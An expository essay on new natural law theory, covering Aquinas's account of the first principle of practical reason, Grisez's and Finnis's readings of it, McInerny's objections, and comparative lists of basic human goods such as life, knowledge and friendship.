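# New Natural Law Theory: Basic Human Goods, How They Are Known, and What Grounds Them

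## Natural law, human nature and the question at issue

New natural law theory is an account of practical reason and morality that the philosopher Germain Grisez began in 1965 and developed over the following decades with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle. It centres on a short list of basic goods, including life, knowledge and friendship. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle hold that people grasp directly that these goods are worth pursuing, without first working out what human nature is and inferring what is good for human beings from it. Critics from the same tradition have replied that this separates ethics from nature, which would be odd for a theory of natural law. Both sides appeal to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274).

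### What makes a theory a natural law theory

Writers use the label "natural law" loosely. Mark Murphy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), notes that some apply it to any view on which some positive moral claims are literally true, while others reserve it for views that rest on a very specific Aristotelian account of purposes in nature. Murphy treats Aquinas as the central case and asks how much of Aquinas's position a given theory shares. He divides that position into seven claims. God gives the natural law; it has authority over all human beings by nature; and all human beings can know it by nature. The good is prior to the right, so whether an act is right depends on how it bears on some good. Right action responds to the good without defect, actions can be defective in various ways, and general rules capture some of those ways.

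A theory can lack one or two of these and still count as a natural law theory. Philippa Foot's and Michael Moore's theories do not appeal to God. John Duns Scotus, Francisco Suárez and John Locke thought that human nature fixes at least part of what the law requires, but that only a further divine command makes it binding. Murphy counts Thomas Hobbes as a full natural law theorist, even though Hobbes's fundamental good is self-preservation.

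Aquinas describes natural law from two sides, one of them theological. In *The Different Kinds of Law* (*Summa Theologiae* I-II, question 91), he argues that God governs the universe by a rational plan, the eternal law, and that everything in the universe has some share in that plan through its inclinations towards its own proper acts and ends. Human beings share in it in a special way because they can understand ends and provide for themselves and others. Aquinas calls this rational sharing in the eternal law "natural law". Other animals also share in the eternal law, but without understanding, so he calls their share "law" only by likeness.

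On its practical side, for the people who live under it, the natural law consists of the basic principles of practical reason, which directs what is to be done, as opposed to theoretical reason, which finds out what is the case. These principles bind by nature, since what is good for human beings is what completes or perfects them given the nature they have, and so the principles bind everyone who shares that nature. People also know them by nature, though only up to a point. In *The Natural Law*, question 94 of the same part, Aquinas says that the most general principles are the same for everyone and known to everyone, whereas particular conclusions hold only for the most part. For example, one should return what someone has left in one's keeping, but not if the owner wants it back in order to attack one's country. Whole peoples can also miss a conclusion, and Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's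 report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong in banditry.

These are two descriptions of one law, from the giver's perspective and the receiver's. Someone could reason well with the principles of practical reason without ever having heard of the eternal law. This is partly why a modern philosopher can discuss Aquinas's account of practical reason and postpone or omit the theology.

### Aquinas's article in outline

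Most of the argument over new natural law theory goes back to the second article of question 94, which is little more than a page long. Its stated topic is whether the natural law contains many precepts or only one. Aquinas answers roughly as follows.

1. The precepts of the natural law stand to practical reason as axioms stand to proof. Both are self-evident: they do not derive from any prior truth, and whoever understands their terms knows them to be true. Some self-evident propositions are plain to everyone, such as that a whole is greater than its part. Others are plain only to people who understand the terms. It takes some learning to see that an angel, having no body, does not fill up a place.
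2. The first thing that anyone grasps about anything is being, and the first axiom, that one may not affirm and deny the same thing at once, rests on that notion. The first thing that practical reason grasps is good, because every agent acts for the sake of an end, and an end has the character of a good.
3. So the first principle of practical reason is that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided. All the other precepts of the natural law rest on this one.
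4. Reason naturally apprehends as good, and therefore as something to pursue, everything towards which human beings have a natural inclination, meaning a tendency that belongs to them as human beings.
5. The precepts follow the order of these inclinations, which has three levels. Like every substance, human beings tend to preserve themselves, and so whatever protects human life belongs to the natural law. Like other animals, they tend towards the union of male and female and the raising of offspring. As rational beings they tend towards knowing the truth about God and living in society, and from this come precepts such as avoiding ignorance and not offending the people one has to live with.

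Aquinas holds that the many precepts have a single root, but in this article he leaves two points unexplained, and the modern dispute grew up around them. The first is what it means for the other precepts to "rest on" the first principle. They might be deduced from it, or they might presuppose it in some weaker way, as all consistent thought presupposes the axiom that the same thing cannot be both affirmed and denied, without deducing anything from it. The second is how reason "naturally apprehends" the objects of inclination as good. It might see their goodness at once, or it might infer it from facts about the inclinations and the nature they belong to. Readers who think human nature must come first can point to the three levels, which sort the precepts by aspects of that nature, while those who think practical reason has its own starting points can point to the claim that the precepts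 are self-evident.

### The textbook reading and Hume's gap

By the middle of the twentieth century, many admirers and critics of Aquinas shared an interpretation of his natural law theory, which Grisez (1965) described at the start of *The First Principle of Practical Reason*. On this reading, the first principle is a command, "Do good and avoid evil", which people find in their conscience as though God had written it there. To learn whether a kind of action is good or evil, they compare it with human nature and see whether it fits. They then deduce what to do. From "Avoid evil" and "Stealing is evil", for example, they conclude "Avoid stealing". Every specific rule of the natural law is derived in this way.

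Grisez did not intend the sketch to represent any single author, but he referred readers to Thomas Higgins's textbook *Man as Man* (revised edition, 1958) for a full presentation along these lines. He saw the same pattern in the Spanish Jesuit Suárez (1548–1617), who held that an act is morally good or bad simply because it agrees or disagrees with human nature, and that the obligation to do or avoid it then comes from God's will. Grisez himself held that Aquinas's first principle directs all purposeful action towards ends and is not a moral command.

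The textbook reading makes it obvious why the theory is one of *natural* law, but it has a well-known weak point. In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume closed a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, by complaining that the moral systems he had met begin with claims about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then shift without notice to claims joined by "ought" or "ought not". He wanted a reason for the step, since he could not see how the new relation could be deduced from others entirely different from it, and he thought that attention to this small point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual modern statement as the apparent idea, that no one can deduce a conclusion containing a moral word such as "ought" from premises that contain none. Whether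 Hume meant this is a separate question, and the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy (2017) describes the paragraph as among the most cited in the *Treatise* and also the most controversial. The objection to the textbook reading is that it derives an "ought", that one ought not to steal, from what looks like an "is", that stealing does not fit human nature. Grisez thought this objection was sound against the textbook but did not affect Aquinas.

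### Grisez, Finnis and Boyle

Grisez (1929–2018) was an American philosopher who taught at Georgetown University in the 1960s and held a chair of Christian ethics at Mount St. Mary's in Maryland from 1979 until he retired in 2009. According to Catholic Bridge's *Explanations and Defenses of the Natural Law Theory*, he studied Aquinas's article and the literature on it from 1960 to 1963 and wrote his commentary in the first three months of 1964. It was published in 1965, and the later work of all three men starts from it.

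John Finnis, born in Adelaide in 1940, came to the subject from law. He had just finished an Oxford doctorate under H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal philosopher of the time, and was teaching for a year at Berkeley when he came across Grisez's book about contraception in a Catholic bookshop. Catholic Bridge's *About John Finnis* credits the book with showing him the outlines of an adequate theory of the first principles of practical reason. In 1966 Hart asked him to write a book titled *Natural Law and Natural Rights* for a series Hart edited. It was published in 1980, and a second edition with a long postscript followed in 2011. The book brought the theory many more readers and its first serious opposition. Grisez recalled that Thomists had seen no need to answer his work until an Oxford don used it in a book from Oxford University Press.

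Joseph Boyle, also an American philosopher, had already written with Grisez on free choice and on euthanasia. In the summer of 1978 he and Grisez worked out the version of the theory that Grisez published in 1983 in *Christian Moral Principles*, the first volume of a long work of moral theology. All three then wrote *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), which argues that nuclear deterrence is immoral and includes a joint statement of the theory. In an article published the same year, they restated the parts of the theory that critics had most often misunderstood. That article is probably the place to start for their considered common position.

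Grisez described his proposal as "not a new natural law theory, but a fresh interpretation" of Aquinas's. That description fits the 1965 article better than the later work. In the 1987 article *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis offered philosophical arguments rather than readings of texts, and warned at the outset that their position differed in various ways from those of Aristotle and Aquinas. Christopher Tollefsen, a later member of the school, speaks of a revival and a revision in his survey *The New Natural Law Theory*. One can therefore think that Grisez misread Aquinas but was right about practical reason, or the reverse.

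### Knowing, grounding and acting

Much of the quarrel between the new natural lawyers and their critics becomes easier to follow once three questions are apart.

Murphy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two main accounts of how people know the basic goods. Derivationism holds that one can infer the goods from a theoretical account of human nature and its capacities. Inclinationism holds that people grasp the goods without inference, by reflecting on what they are inclined to pursue. For example, people who find themselves seeking friendship see on reflection that friendship is good. The textbook reading is a form of derivationism, while new natural law theory is a form of inclinationism.

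Accounts of what makes the basic goods good differ widely. A follower of Hobbes says that a thing is good because people desire it. An Aristotelian says that it is good because it perfects a being with a certain nature, so different things are good for an oak and for a dog. A Platonist says that knowledge or beauty is good in itself, and that human nature determines only how much of it humans can attain. Murphy reports that Aquinas and most of the natural law tradition give the Aristotelian answer.

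A person can recognise a good without knowing what they ought to do. A robber who kills for money may want the money for the sake of genuine goods, and a natural law theorist still has to explain why the killing is wrong. New natural lawyers therefore treat knowledge of the goods as prior to moral judgment. Moral judgment enters when a person has to choose among goods, or among ways of pursuing them, and it requires a further principle.

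An answer to the question of how we know what is good does not settle what makes it good, because the order in which we learn things can differ from the order in which they explain one another. A walker who sees smoke behind a ridge concludes that something is burning. The walker learns of the smoke first, but the fire explains the smoke. Aquinas describes the same pattern in *The Eternal Law*, question 93, where he remarks that someone who cannot see the sun itself may know it by its rays. Philosophers use the word "grounding" for the relation in which one fact makes another fact hold. Like causation, grounding has a direction that does not depend on which fact anyone learns first, but it need not be causal. Fire produces smoke over time, whereas the fact that a figure has three sides makes it a triangle without causing anything.

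The distinction between how the goods are known and what grounds them allows for a possibility that the textbook reading doesn't consider. People may know that knowledge and friendship are good without consulting any theory of human nature, even if these things are good because of what human beings are. A child who wants to know why the sky is blue, for example, grasps that knowledge is good long before any philosopher explains what makes it good.

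It is harder to say whether the combination is stable, and the same example shows why. Someone who knew that damp wood was burning behind the ridge could predict the smoke without looking up. If human nature grounds the goods as the Aristotelian thinks, a good enough account of human nature ought to let us predict the goods in a similar way, but the new natural lawyers reject that inference from nature to goods. In his entry, Murphy finds it hard to see how anyone could accept that nature explains why certain things are goods and still rule out derivationist knowledge entirely. A defender has to say either that the goods do not depend on human nature in this way, or that they do but the inference still fails.

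## Grisez's reading of the first principle of practical reason

Grisez's 1965 article interprets Aquinas's principle that good is to be done and pursued and evil avoided. Grisez argues that this is a different principle from the textbook version, "Do good and avoid evil". On his reading, Aquinas's principle applies before any moral question arises, and nobody can deduce a definite rule from it. Much of his case depends on Aquinas's comparison with the principle of non-contradiction, that one may not affirm and deny the same thing at once.

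### A principle that is not a premise

Grisez points out that the principle of noncontradiction, that nothing can both be and not be, serves as a premise only in arguments that refute a supposition by drawing a contradiction from it. In all other thinking, it is a condition that the thinker has to respect. For example, a student proving that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles must not contradict herself, but her premises are axioms about lines and angles. She could learn nothing about triangles from the principle of noncontradiction alone.

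He explains this by the notion of being, on which the principle rests. Whatever exists is something definite, but that leaves open what it is. Being is not a particular kind of thing with its own character, so one cannot deduce the character of oaks or triangles from the fact that they are beings. The principle therefore makes it possible to think about anything, but people cannot learn from it what any particular thing is like.

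Grisez thinks that "good" in the practical principle similarly refers to every human good without naming any one in particular. If it named only life, for example, then knowledge and friendship would either not be human goods or be good only so far as they served life. Grisez holds that philosophers have built lopsided systems of ethics by singling out one good like this. He faults the utilitarians for recognising only the inclination towards pleasure and away from pain, and Kant for treating the value of acting reasonably as though it were the whole human good.

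So the precepts about life, knowledge and the rest are each self-evident. They presuppose the first principle, as geometry presupposes consistency, but are not deduced from it. This is Grisez's account of what it means for the other precepts to "rest on" the first, one of the points Aquinas left unexplained. Grisez compares the first principle to a basic tool that a worker uses to make all the other tools for a job.

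Grisez distinguishes self-evident truths from statements that are true by definition. "Stealing is wrong" is true by definition if "stealing" means taking unjustly, so it is useless as a starting point. His example of a self-evident truth is "Rust is an oxide". A child can use the word "rust" correctly without knowing this, because it concerns what rust is and not merely how people use the word. The example is awkward, since chemists had to discover it and few readers would call it self-evident, but it shows that, for Grisez, people may need experience to see a self-evident truth.

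The Belgian historian Odon Lottin had proposed that the first principle is a kind of form that reason imposes on various matters. Grisez found this attractive but wrong. He held that people form the principle by reflecting, and that they know it as truly as they know that life is to be preserved. They use it whenever they think about what to do, which makes it hard to notice, and it usually takes philosophy to make them aware of it.

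### Why "pursued" matters

People *do* actions to *pursue* things like health or knowledge. The textbook formula leaves out "pursue," and Grisez thinks that this omission loses Aquinas's theory. In his reading, the good in the first principle is primarily the end for which someone acts, and secondarily the goodness of the action.

An end can be good even when the act that achieves it is wrong. A surgeon who saves a patient with a stolen kidney has acted wrongly, but the patient's life is still a good. If "good" in the first principle meant only morally good action, moral reasoning would also be circular, because people would have to do good acts but the principle would include no standard for identifying them. If people start from ends, they can reason from something other than the moral quality of acts. Grisez supports this reading with other texts, including Aquinas's denial that the ultimate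 end of human beings could consist in morally good action, since such action serves further goods.

The history also gives some support to Grisez's reading. Around 1160 Stephen of Tournai defined natural law as an innate principle for doing good and avoiding evil, with no mention of pursuit, and Grisez could find nobody before Aquinas who stated the precept as Aquinas did. Suárez most characteristically says that the upright is to be done and the wrong avoided. He confined his inquiry to strict obligations, so it leaves out acts that are neither commanded nor forbidden. Grisez reads Aquinas's principle as covering these acts too, because an end makes some actions necessary and others merely helpful. For example, someone who sees the point of music has a reason to learn the cello but no obligation to.

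Aquinas justifies the principle by the claim that every agent acts for an end. Grisez takes this to mean that every agent has a direction, not that fire and rain have purposes. He compares this direction to the solubility of sugar held over a cup of coffee. Solubility is a real feature of the sugar before it dissolves, but one can describe it only by mentioning a process that has not happened. In human beings, who can think about where they are heading, the direction takes the form of a purpose.

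### Knowing what is not yet real

In theoretical knowledge, Grisez writes, "the world calls the turn", but in practical knowledge the mind does, so the thought comes first and the thing has to come to match it. If there is no hedge along a road, someone who judges that there is one is mistaken, but the bare ground does not make it a mistake to judge that a hedge is to be planted there. Grisez's own example is the judgment that philosophers should do more work on the foundations of natural law theories. If they have not done it, the situation has to change to fit the judgment.

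Practical knowledge is therefore more than theoretical knowledge that someone happens to find useful. Grisez holds that practical reason has its own kind of truth, which consists in anticipating something that human action could bring about and directing effort towards it. In his view, practical reason cannot invent its objects freely, because it is limited to possibilities that experience suggests and can direct people only towards what they have some natural inclination to seek.

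Grisez concludes that in "Knowledge is to be pursued", the words "is to be" have the same role as "is" in an ordinary statement. An ordinary statement joins subject and predicate by asserting, while a practical principle joins a good to action by prescribing. In his view, the English philosopher G. E. Moore mistakenly treated such words as reporting a property that knowledge has, a sort of built-in obligatoriness. This is also why Grisez thinks Hume was right to deny that facts alone yield an "ought".

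### A prescription that is not a command

Grisez holds that the first principle of practical reason prescribes but is not an order. He draws on Aquinas's distinction between "Do this" and "This is to be done". According to Grisez, "Do this" carries motive force from an earlier act of will, because whoever gives the order already wants the thing done. "This is to be done" gives rational direction without supplying motive force.

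Grisez argues that the first principle cannot be a command because it has to come before any act of will. People cannot want an end without some grasp of it as worth having, and the first principles of practical reason are that grasp. A divine command can guide people only if they already accept that God's will deserves to be followed, which is itself a practical principle. Without that principle, Grisez says, God could compel behaviour but could not direct human action. He is again arguing against Suárez, who traced obligation to God's will. In Grisez's view, adding force of will to a theoretical truth does not make it practical. He held to this in 1988 when he answered the Redemptorist priest Brian Johnstone, who had criticised his account of practical reason.

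In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez also argues that the command to do good and avoid evil, understood morally, is not self-evident, because anyone given it can reasonably ask why. But a person who asks "Why should I do this?" is asking what good the action would achieve, and so already relies on the principle that action is for the sake of some good.

### What a robber's reasoning has in common with anyone else's

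A man who has lost his job robs a petrol station to pay his family's rent. He reasons that his children need a home, that the home costs money, that there is money in the till, and that the cashier will hand it over if threatened.

Grisez's first principle covers much of the man's reasoning. He follows it when he treats his children's need as a reason to act and looks for a means. It also explains why he would drop the plan if he learned that the station had shut, since the robbery could then achieve nothing. He wants the money as a means to his children's shelter and health, which are real goods even when he pursues them by robbery.

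The principle does not cover the step from "a threat would work" to "so I'll threaten the cashier". The cashier's life and safety are also goods, and they give the man a reason not to make the threat. He could act on the reasons on either side and still be acting for a good, so neither the first principle nor the principles that name particular goods are enough to settle which he should choose. That choice requires a further principle, which the new natural lawyers call the first principle of morality. *Christian Moral Principles* accordingly divides practical reasoning into a phase about what one might do, which the robber manages competently, and a phase about what one ought to do, where he goes wrong.

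This is what Grisez means when he denies that the first principle is a moral one. If it were "Do morally good acts", then either the robber would not be reasoning practically at all, which is hard to believe of someone who plans so carefully, or his reasoning would have its own principles outside the natural law. Grisez accepts neither option. He cites Aquinas's remark that false practical judgments, like false theoretical ones, start from sound first principles and go wrong in how people use them.

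This fits badly with Grisez's statement in the 1965 article that bad action meets the requirement of the first principle "less perfectly" than good action does. If the requirement is only that an action aim at some intelligible good, the robbery meets it as fully as a day's paid work would. The statement makes better sense if the principle concerns all the goods that an action affects, because the robber serves one good and damages another. But then the principle is already partly a moral standard.

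### McInerny's objections

In *The Principles of Natural Law*, Ralph McInerny (1980), a leading interpreter of Aquinas, responded to Grisez's article and Finnis's new book. He liked much in both, especially their emphasis on what fulfils people more than on what they must not do. But he found Grisez's article obscure where it most needed to be clear.

McInerny reads Aquinas's article differently. He takes "good" to mean what completes or perfects whoever seeks it, so the first precept directs people to their ultimate end, and the other precepts direct them to the parts of that end. Inclinations that human beings share with other animals come under the natural law only when people pursue their objects rationally and responsibly. Sex as such, in his example, is not a human good. On this reading, reasonableness is part of the good from the start, so a robber does not follow the first precept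 at all, because robbery is incompatible with his true end. On Grisez's reading, the robber follows the precept and goes wrong afterwards.

Each interpretation has textual support. In question 90 of the same treatise, Aquinas identifies the first principle of practical reason with the ultimate end, which favours McInerny, and Grisez also cites the passage. In question 94, however, Aquinas argues from the claim that *every* agent acts for an end, which favours Grisez because robbers are agents too. Grisez reconciles the two passages by saying that the will necessarily seeks some ultimate end, but that nature does not settle which definite good that end is, so people settle it for themselves by a basic commitment. McInerny takes the end as given. This is probably the underlying disagreement, and the short text of question 94 does not resolve it.

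McInerny also thinks that Grisez and Finnis separate practical from theoretical reason too sharply. For Aquinas, knowledge can be practical in its object, in the way one considers that object, or in one's purpose in considering it. Even a factual statement about a house is slightly practical, since a house is something people can make, so a statement's grammatical form doesn't settle whether it is practical or theoretical. McInerny adds that a mind that "calls the turn" on the world sounds like a craftsman shaping material, which fits Aquinas's account of art, not his account of moral judgment.

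The point about degrees is a good one. Grisez reserves the word "practical" for thinking that prescribes, which makes it easy to overlook intermediate cases, such as a doctor's knowledge of what keeps people healthy. But McInerny goes too far when he says that knowledge of the world is irrelevant to practical reason as Grisez and Finnis understand it. In the 1965 article, Grisez says repeatedly that practical knowledge presupposes experience, but he denies that one can derive the first principles from it.

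McInerny argues that Aquinas treats the first principles as already moral. He cites question 100 of the same part of the *Summa*, where Aquinas asks whether the moral precepts of the Old Testament law belong to the natural law, and groups the first principles of natural law with the moral precepts. McInerny thinks this leaves little doubt that Aquinas would call the principles moral. Grisez and Finnis both deny that they are, but McInerny notes that their motives differ. Finnis thinks that the principles acquire moral force only when people apply them to particular projects and actions, whereas Grisez wants principles that guide good and bad people alike. McInerny objects that a person cannot then be good simply by being guided by them.

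Grisez would presumably agree, since he thinks it takes more than the first principles to make someone good. McInerny also gives up much of the objection. He says that the terminology matters little, and allows that precepts which only point to the end may be "less properly moral precepts" than those that direct people to means. He suspects that Grisez and Finnis wanted to say this. His last complaint, that they deny any objective ranking among the goods, is separate from the reading of the first principle.

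### The reply of 1981

Finnis and Grisez (1981) replied in *The Basic Principles of Natural Law* that McInerny had misunderstood their theories, judged their interpretation of Aquinas by his own while assuming his own was correct, and mixed philosophical and historical criticism in a way that clarified neither. According to Catholic Bridge, McInerny repeated some of his criticisms the next year in *Ethica Thomistica*.

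They have a case on the first charge, at least about the supposed irrelevance of knowledge about the world. The second charge is only partly fair. McInerny does begin with his own summary of Aquinas and judges the others by it, but he also cites question 100 as independent evidence, which anyone who attributes to Aquinas the view that the principles are "pre-moral" has to address.

The third charge is the most useful. McInerny's main argument against Finnis on the ranking of goods is that Aquinas and Aristotle both recognised a hierarchy, but Finnis had already said in his book that he was setting Aquinas's order aside. Still, Grisez had invited some of this mixing of interpretation with philosophical argument. He wrote in 1965 that his main purpose was to clarify Aquinas's idea for current thinking, not to contribute to the history of natural law.

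### Whether the principle is true

The article's reading of Aquinas persuaded some people who did not share the rest of the theory. The theologian Matthew Levering (2006) quotes the philosopher Martin Rhonheimer, who credits the article with a decisive push towards a better interpretation of Aquinas, though he holds a position "by no means identical" with Grisez's. Catholic Bridge reports that Grisez still thought the article sound in 2010, except for some statements in its last part on matters where he had come to think Aquinas mistaken. That part discusses the ultimate end, so the deepest disagreement with McInerny over the text may have mattered less to him by then.

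Independently of Aquinas, the argument for the principle is that it explains how people can act wrongly for a reason. People can follow the robber's reasoning, and even feel its pull, while thinking that he did wrong. An account on which he had no reason at all would fail to explain this.

A person can fall short of the first principle without doing anything immoral. This gives Grisez a reply to a critic who might object that if every deliberate action satisfies the principle, even a robber's, then it describes action and directs nobody. The comparison with non-contradiction helps him here, because people do contradict themselves, and when they notice, they have a reason to think again. Similarly, *Christian Moral Principles* describes someone who stops on finding that what they are doing cannot achieve any intelligible good. A clerk who discovers that the office receiving her weekly forms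 closed last year has done nothing immoral, but she has a reason to stop filling them in.

Spite is harder to explain on this reading. A vandal who smashes a bus shelter just to smash it is not obviously pursuing any good. A defender can reply that the vandal wanted excitement or a sense of getting even, and sometimes that will be right. The defender can also say that the vandal acted on impulse and not for a reason, since Grisez allows that impulses can move people without any practical principle. Because both replies are available, it is difficult to say what would count as a counterexample.

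The analogy is also limited, because the practical principle rules out very little that anyone seriously considers doing, while non-contradiction rules out many combinations of beliefs that people are tempted to hold. Grisez accepts this and says that the practical principle cannot guide action by itself. Definite guidance has to come from the other self-evident principles, which direct people to particular goods such as life and knowledge.

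## The basic goods and what makes them basic

The first principle directs people to pursue good without naming any specific good, so Grisez, Finnis and Boyle need a list of goods and a test for what belongs on it. The fullest definitions are in their 1987 joint article. Catholic Bridge reports that Grisez still thought that part of the article sound in 2012.

### Reasons that need no further reason

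Grisez and colleagues distinguish a person's purpose in acting from the "good" that makes the purpose worth pursuing. When someone who feels ill goes to the doctor, her purpose is to get better, a state of affairs that she will either achieve or not. The good is health, which also gives her a reason to sleep and to wear a seat belt, and which she will never finish pursuing. Getting better is one instance of that good. Similarly, Grisez remarks in *Christian Moral Principles* that peacemakers settle particular conflicts but commit themselves to harmony among people, which no single settlement fully achieves.

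Some goods, such as money, give people a reason to act only because of what people can do with them. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle call these goods instrumental. A basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason. The three argue that there must be basic goods, because people do stop deliberating and start acting, which they could not do if every reason depended on another. This shows that each chain of reasons ends somewhere, but not that all chains end in the same few goods.

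A basic good can also be useful. People want health for its own sake and so that they can look after their children, but it is a basic good because it would be worth having even if it served no further purpose. Grisez adds that basic goods are aspects of persons, not possessions. Being healthy or knowing something is part of how a person is, while a full warehouse is something its owner has and may find useful.

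Basic goods also differ from objects of feeling. A three-year-old may plan cleverly to get a biscuit, but the planning only serves a craving. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle call what the child wants a "goal", meaning something concrete that one can imagine and feel drawn to. Adults usually have both a goal and a reason. A hungry man wants this plate of stew, and he also has a reason to eat, which is to stay alive.

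Wanting something does not make it a basic good. Finnis points out that people have urges to be cruel and to take more than their share, and that these urges need explaining in a way that curiosity does not. He also leaves moral virtues off his list, since he regards courage and generosity as ways of pursuing the goods well. The 1987 article adds that people need moral principles to tell real virtues from traits their society happens to admire, as free Athenians admired a justice that let them keep slaves.

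### Asking what an action is for

To find the basic goods, one asks "What for?" of an action and keeps asking until a further answer adds nothing.

A woman gets up early on a Sunday to dig her allotment. She digs to plant potatoes, and she plants them so that she and her children can eat. Most people would find it silly to ask why they should eat, because people who don't eat die. Her final reason is therefore life. She could add that she wants to live to see her grandchildren, but the digging already makes sense without that. Grisez traces a similar series of reasons in *Christian Moral Principles*, from work to money to food.

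The man on the next plot is digging too. Potatoes are cheap at the shop and he gives most of his away, so he is not doing it for food. He says he likes to grow them well. If someone asks what that is for, he may not understand the question. His final reason for digging is to exercise a skill for its own sake.

Grisez warns that the answers need to be analysed. "For fun" sometimes means only that a person is acting for the good in the activity itself, as the gardener is. At other times it means that doing what one feels like relieves tension, which Grisez counts as a small part of inner harmony. The answer "out of patriotism" can be broken down into a view about community and personal integrity. Grand words such as "self-realisation" often just restate the idea of good.

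Grisez, Finnis and Boyle leave self-respect off their list of basic goods, although it looks like a final reason for acting. An alcoholic who has lost his self-respect can regain it only by regaining the health and integrity that drinking has damaged, so he pursues it by pursuing other goods. Self-respect is also instrumentally useful, since people without it lack the energy to pursue much else.

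The sifting is also where the method is open to challenge. A miser's chain of reasons may stop at money, which he says he wants for its own sake. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle would not add money to the list, because they would say that feeling has led him to fixate on something whose only intelligible value is its use. This seems right, but it is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and nobody could reach it just by recording people's answers. The questions produce candidates, and readers then have to consider whether each is good in itself. Finnis accepts this, and in his 1980 book he presents his list by asking readers whether they agree.

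### The lists

The table compares Aquinas's goods with three lists from the new natural lawyers and two from other philosophers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy doubts that Aquinas meant his list to be complete. The third new natural law list is the one Grisez gave in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment* (2001), after he had added marriage. The last two columns give Murphy's list and Sophie Grace Chappell's, as the philosopher David Oderberg set them out in a passage quoted in *Let's Work This Out*, a paper on whether work is a basic good.

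| | Aquinas | Finnis, 1980 | Grisez, 1983 | Grisez, 2001 | Murphy, 2001 | Chappell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Life | Life | Life, health, handing on life | Life, bodily integrity, health | Life | Life; physical and mental health and harmony |
| Marriage and children | Union of the sexes, raising offspring | Having children perhaps part of life | Part of life | Marriage | – | – |
| Knowledge | Truth, above all about God | Knowledge | Knowledge and appreciation of beauty | Knowledge and aesthetic experience | Knowledge | Truth and the knowledge of it |
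| Beauty | – | Aesthetic experience | With knowledge | With knowledge | Aesthetic experience | Aesthetic value |
| Work and play | – | Play | Skilful work and play | Skilled performance in work and play | Excellence in play and work | Achievements |
| Other people | Living in society | Friendship | Justice and friendship | Harmony with others | Friendship and community | Friendship; fairness; people |
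| Order in oneself | Reasonable conduct | Practical reasonableness | Self-integration; practical reasonableness or authenticity | Inner composure; inner consistency | Excellence in agency; inner peace | Reason, rationality and reasonableness |
| Religion | Under knowledge | Religion | Religion or holiness | Harmony with a more-than-human reality | Religion | Contemplation of God, if God exists |
| Others | – | – | – | – | Happiness | Pleasure and avoiding pain; the natural world |

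Oderberg thought it encouraging that life, knowledge, friendship and aesthetic experience appear on every modern list he compared. Some differences between the lists are substantial, but many are only about grouping. Finnis says the number of goods on his list, seven, has no special significance, and he later moved aesthetic experience under knowledge, where Grisez already had it.

Finnis first called one of his goods "play". In the 2011 postscript to his book, he described it instead as excellence in performance for its own sake, whether in work or play. Tollefsen (2020), in *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*, defends the change. The standards of play are internal to it, since no one can play chess well except by the rules of chess. Work also has to meet an outside need, such as a patient's health. But a physician who cares about the patient's recovery can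 also care about practising medicine well, and this second concern is for the same good that a chess player pursues. Tollefsen argues that children's games count too, because even a baby who crawls away to be chased is following a rudimentary rule.

*Let's Work This Out* argues that work has only instrumental value. Teaching is worthwhile because it spreads knowledge, and medicine because it restores health. Prisoners made to break rocks for no purpose are still working, but their work is worthless. This is a good argument against listing work itself as a basic good. It is weaker against the revised good, because the prisoners are not exercising skill for its own sake. Murphy uses Alasdair MacIntyre's example of two fishing crews that bring in equally large catches, one by skill and the other by luck. Only the skilful crew has the further good of having fished well.

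Grisez, Finnis and Boyle also stopped using moral terms to describe several goods. Grisez's 1983 list included justice and holiness, but in their 1987 article they replaced these with harmony with other people and peace with God or some other higher source of meaning. They explained that people can pursue these goods immorally, so a precise description should not assume that people pursue them well. Thieves in a gang may be truly loyal to one another, for example, and their loyalty is a defective instance of the good that honest friends enjoy. The change also keeps the list consistent with Grisez's claim that the first principles come before moral judgment.

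The largest addition was marriage, which Grisez made an eighth good in 1993 (Porter 1996, *"Direct" and "Indirect" in Grisez's Moral Theory*). Finnis later added it too.

### Goods that include a choice

Grisez calls goods like friendship "reflexive" because choosing is part of what they are, and goods like health "substantive" because it is not. Two people are friends only if each chooses to act for the other. A patient's health gives a physician a reason to make choices, but it does not consist in those choices.

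Life, knowledge and skilful performance are substantive goods. People have some share in them before they deliberately pursue anything, as gifts of nature and of the culture they grow up in. A child is alive and has learned to talk long before she can decide to look after her health or to study. The reflexive goods are all forms of harmony between people, among one's own feelings, between one's judgments and actions, or with whatever higher source of meaning one believes in. Finnis's "practical reasonableness" covers the two that concern the person's inner life.

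Reflexive goods include choices, so people can achieve a counterfeit of them. A man who has decided to cheat his business partner may feel a conflict between his judgment and his choice. He can end it by dropping the plan or by persuading himself that his partner deserves it. Both make his judgment and choice consistent, but Grisez and colleagues say that only dropping the plan is compatible with full human fulfilment, since his judgment must also be true. Health has no similar counterfeit, because a thief can be as healthy as anyone else.

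Grisez describes marriage as both reflexive and substantive. It involves a commitment that the spouses choose and also fulfils a bodily capacity. No other good on the list combines the two.

### Disputed members

Pleasure is the most obvious omission from Finnis's list of basic goods. Cordeiro Rodrigues (2016), in *Can Natural Law Provide an Adequate Account of Normativity?*, reports the complaint that Finnis overlooked a good that people usually accept, and Chappell lists pleasure and the avoidance of pain together. Finnis replies with Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while your body floated in a tank. Finnis thinks a sensible person would refuse, because people want to make discoveries and have friends, not just experience doing so. In his view, pleasure is an aspect of taking part in real goods.

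The experience machine is good evidence that pleasure is not the only good. It does not show that pleasure isn't a good at all, since someone could refuse the machine and still count pleasure as one reason among several. Grisez, Finnis and Boyle argue more directly that pleasure and pain move people through feeling and are not in themselves reasons. Pain is useful as a warning, and Finnis adds that a person born unable to feel it is likely to die young. On their account, what is bad about pain is the inner disturbance it usually causes, so someone who asks for an anaesthetic is acting for inner peace.

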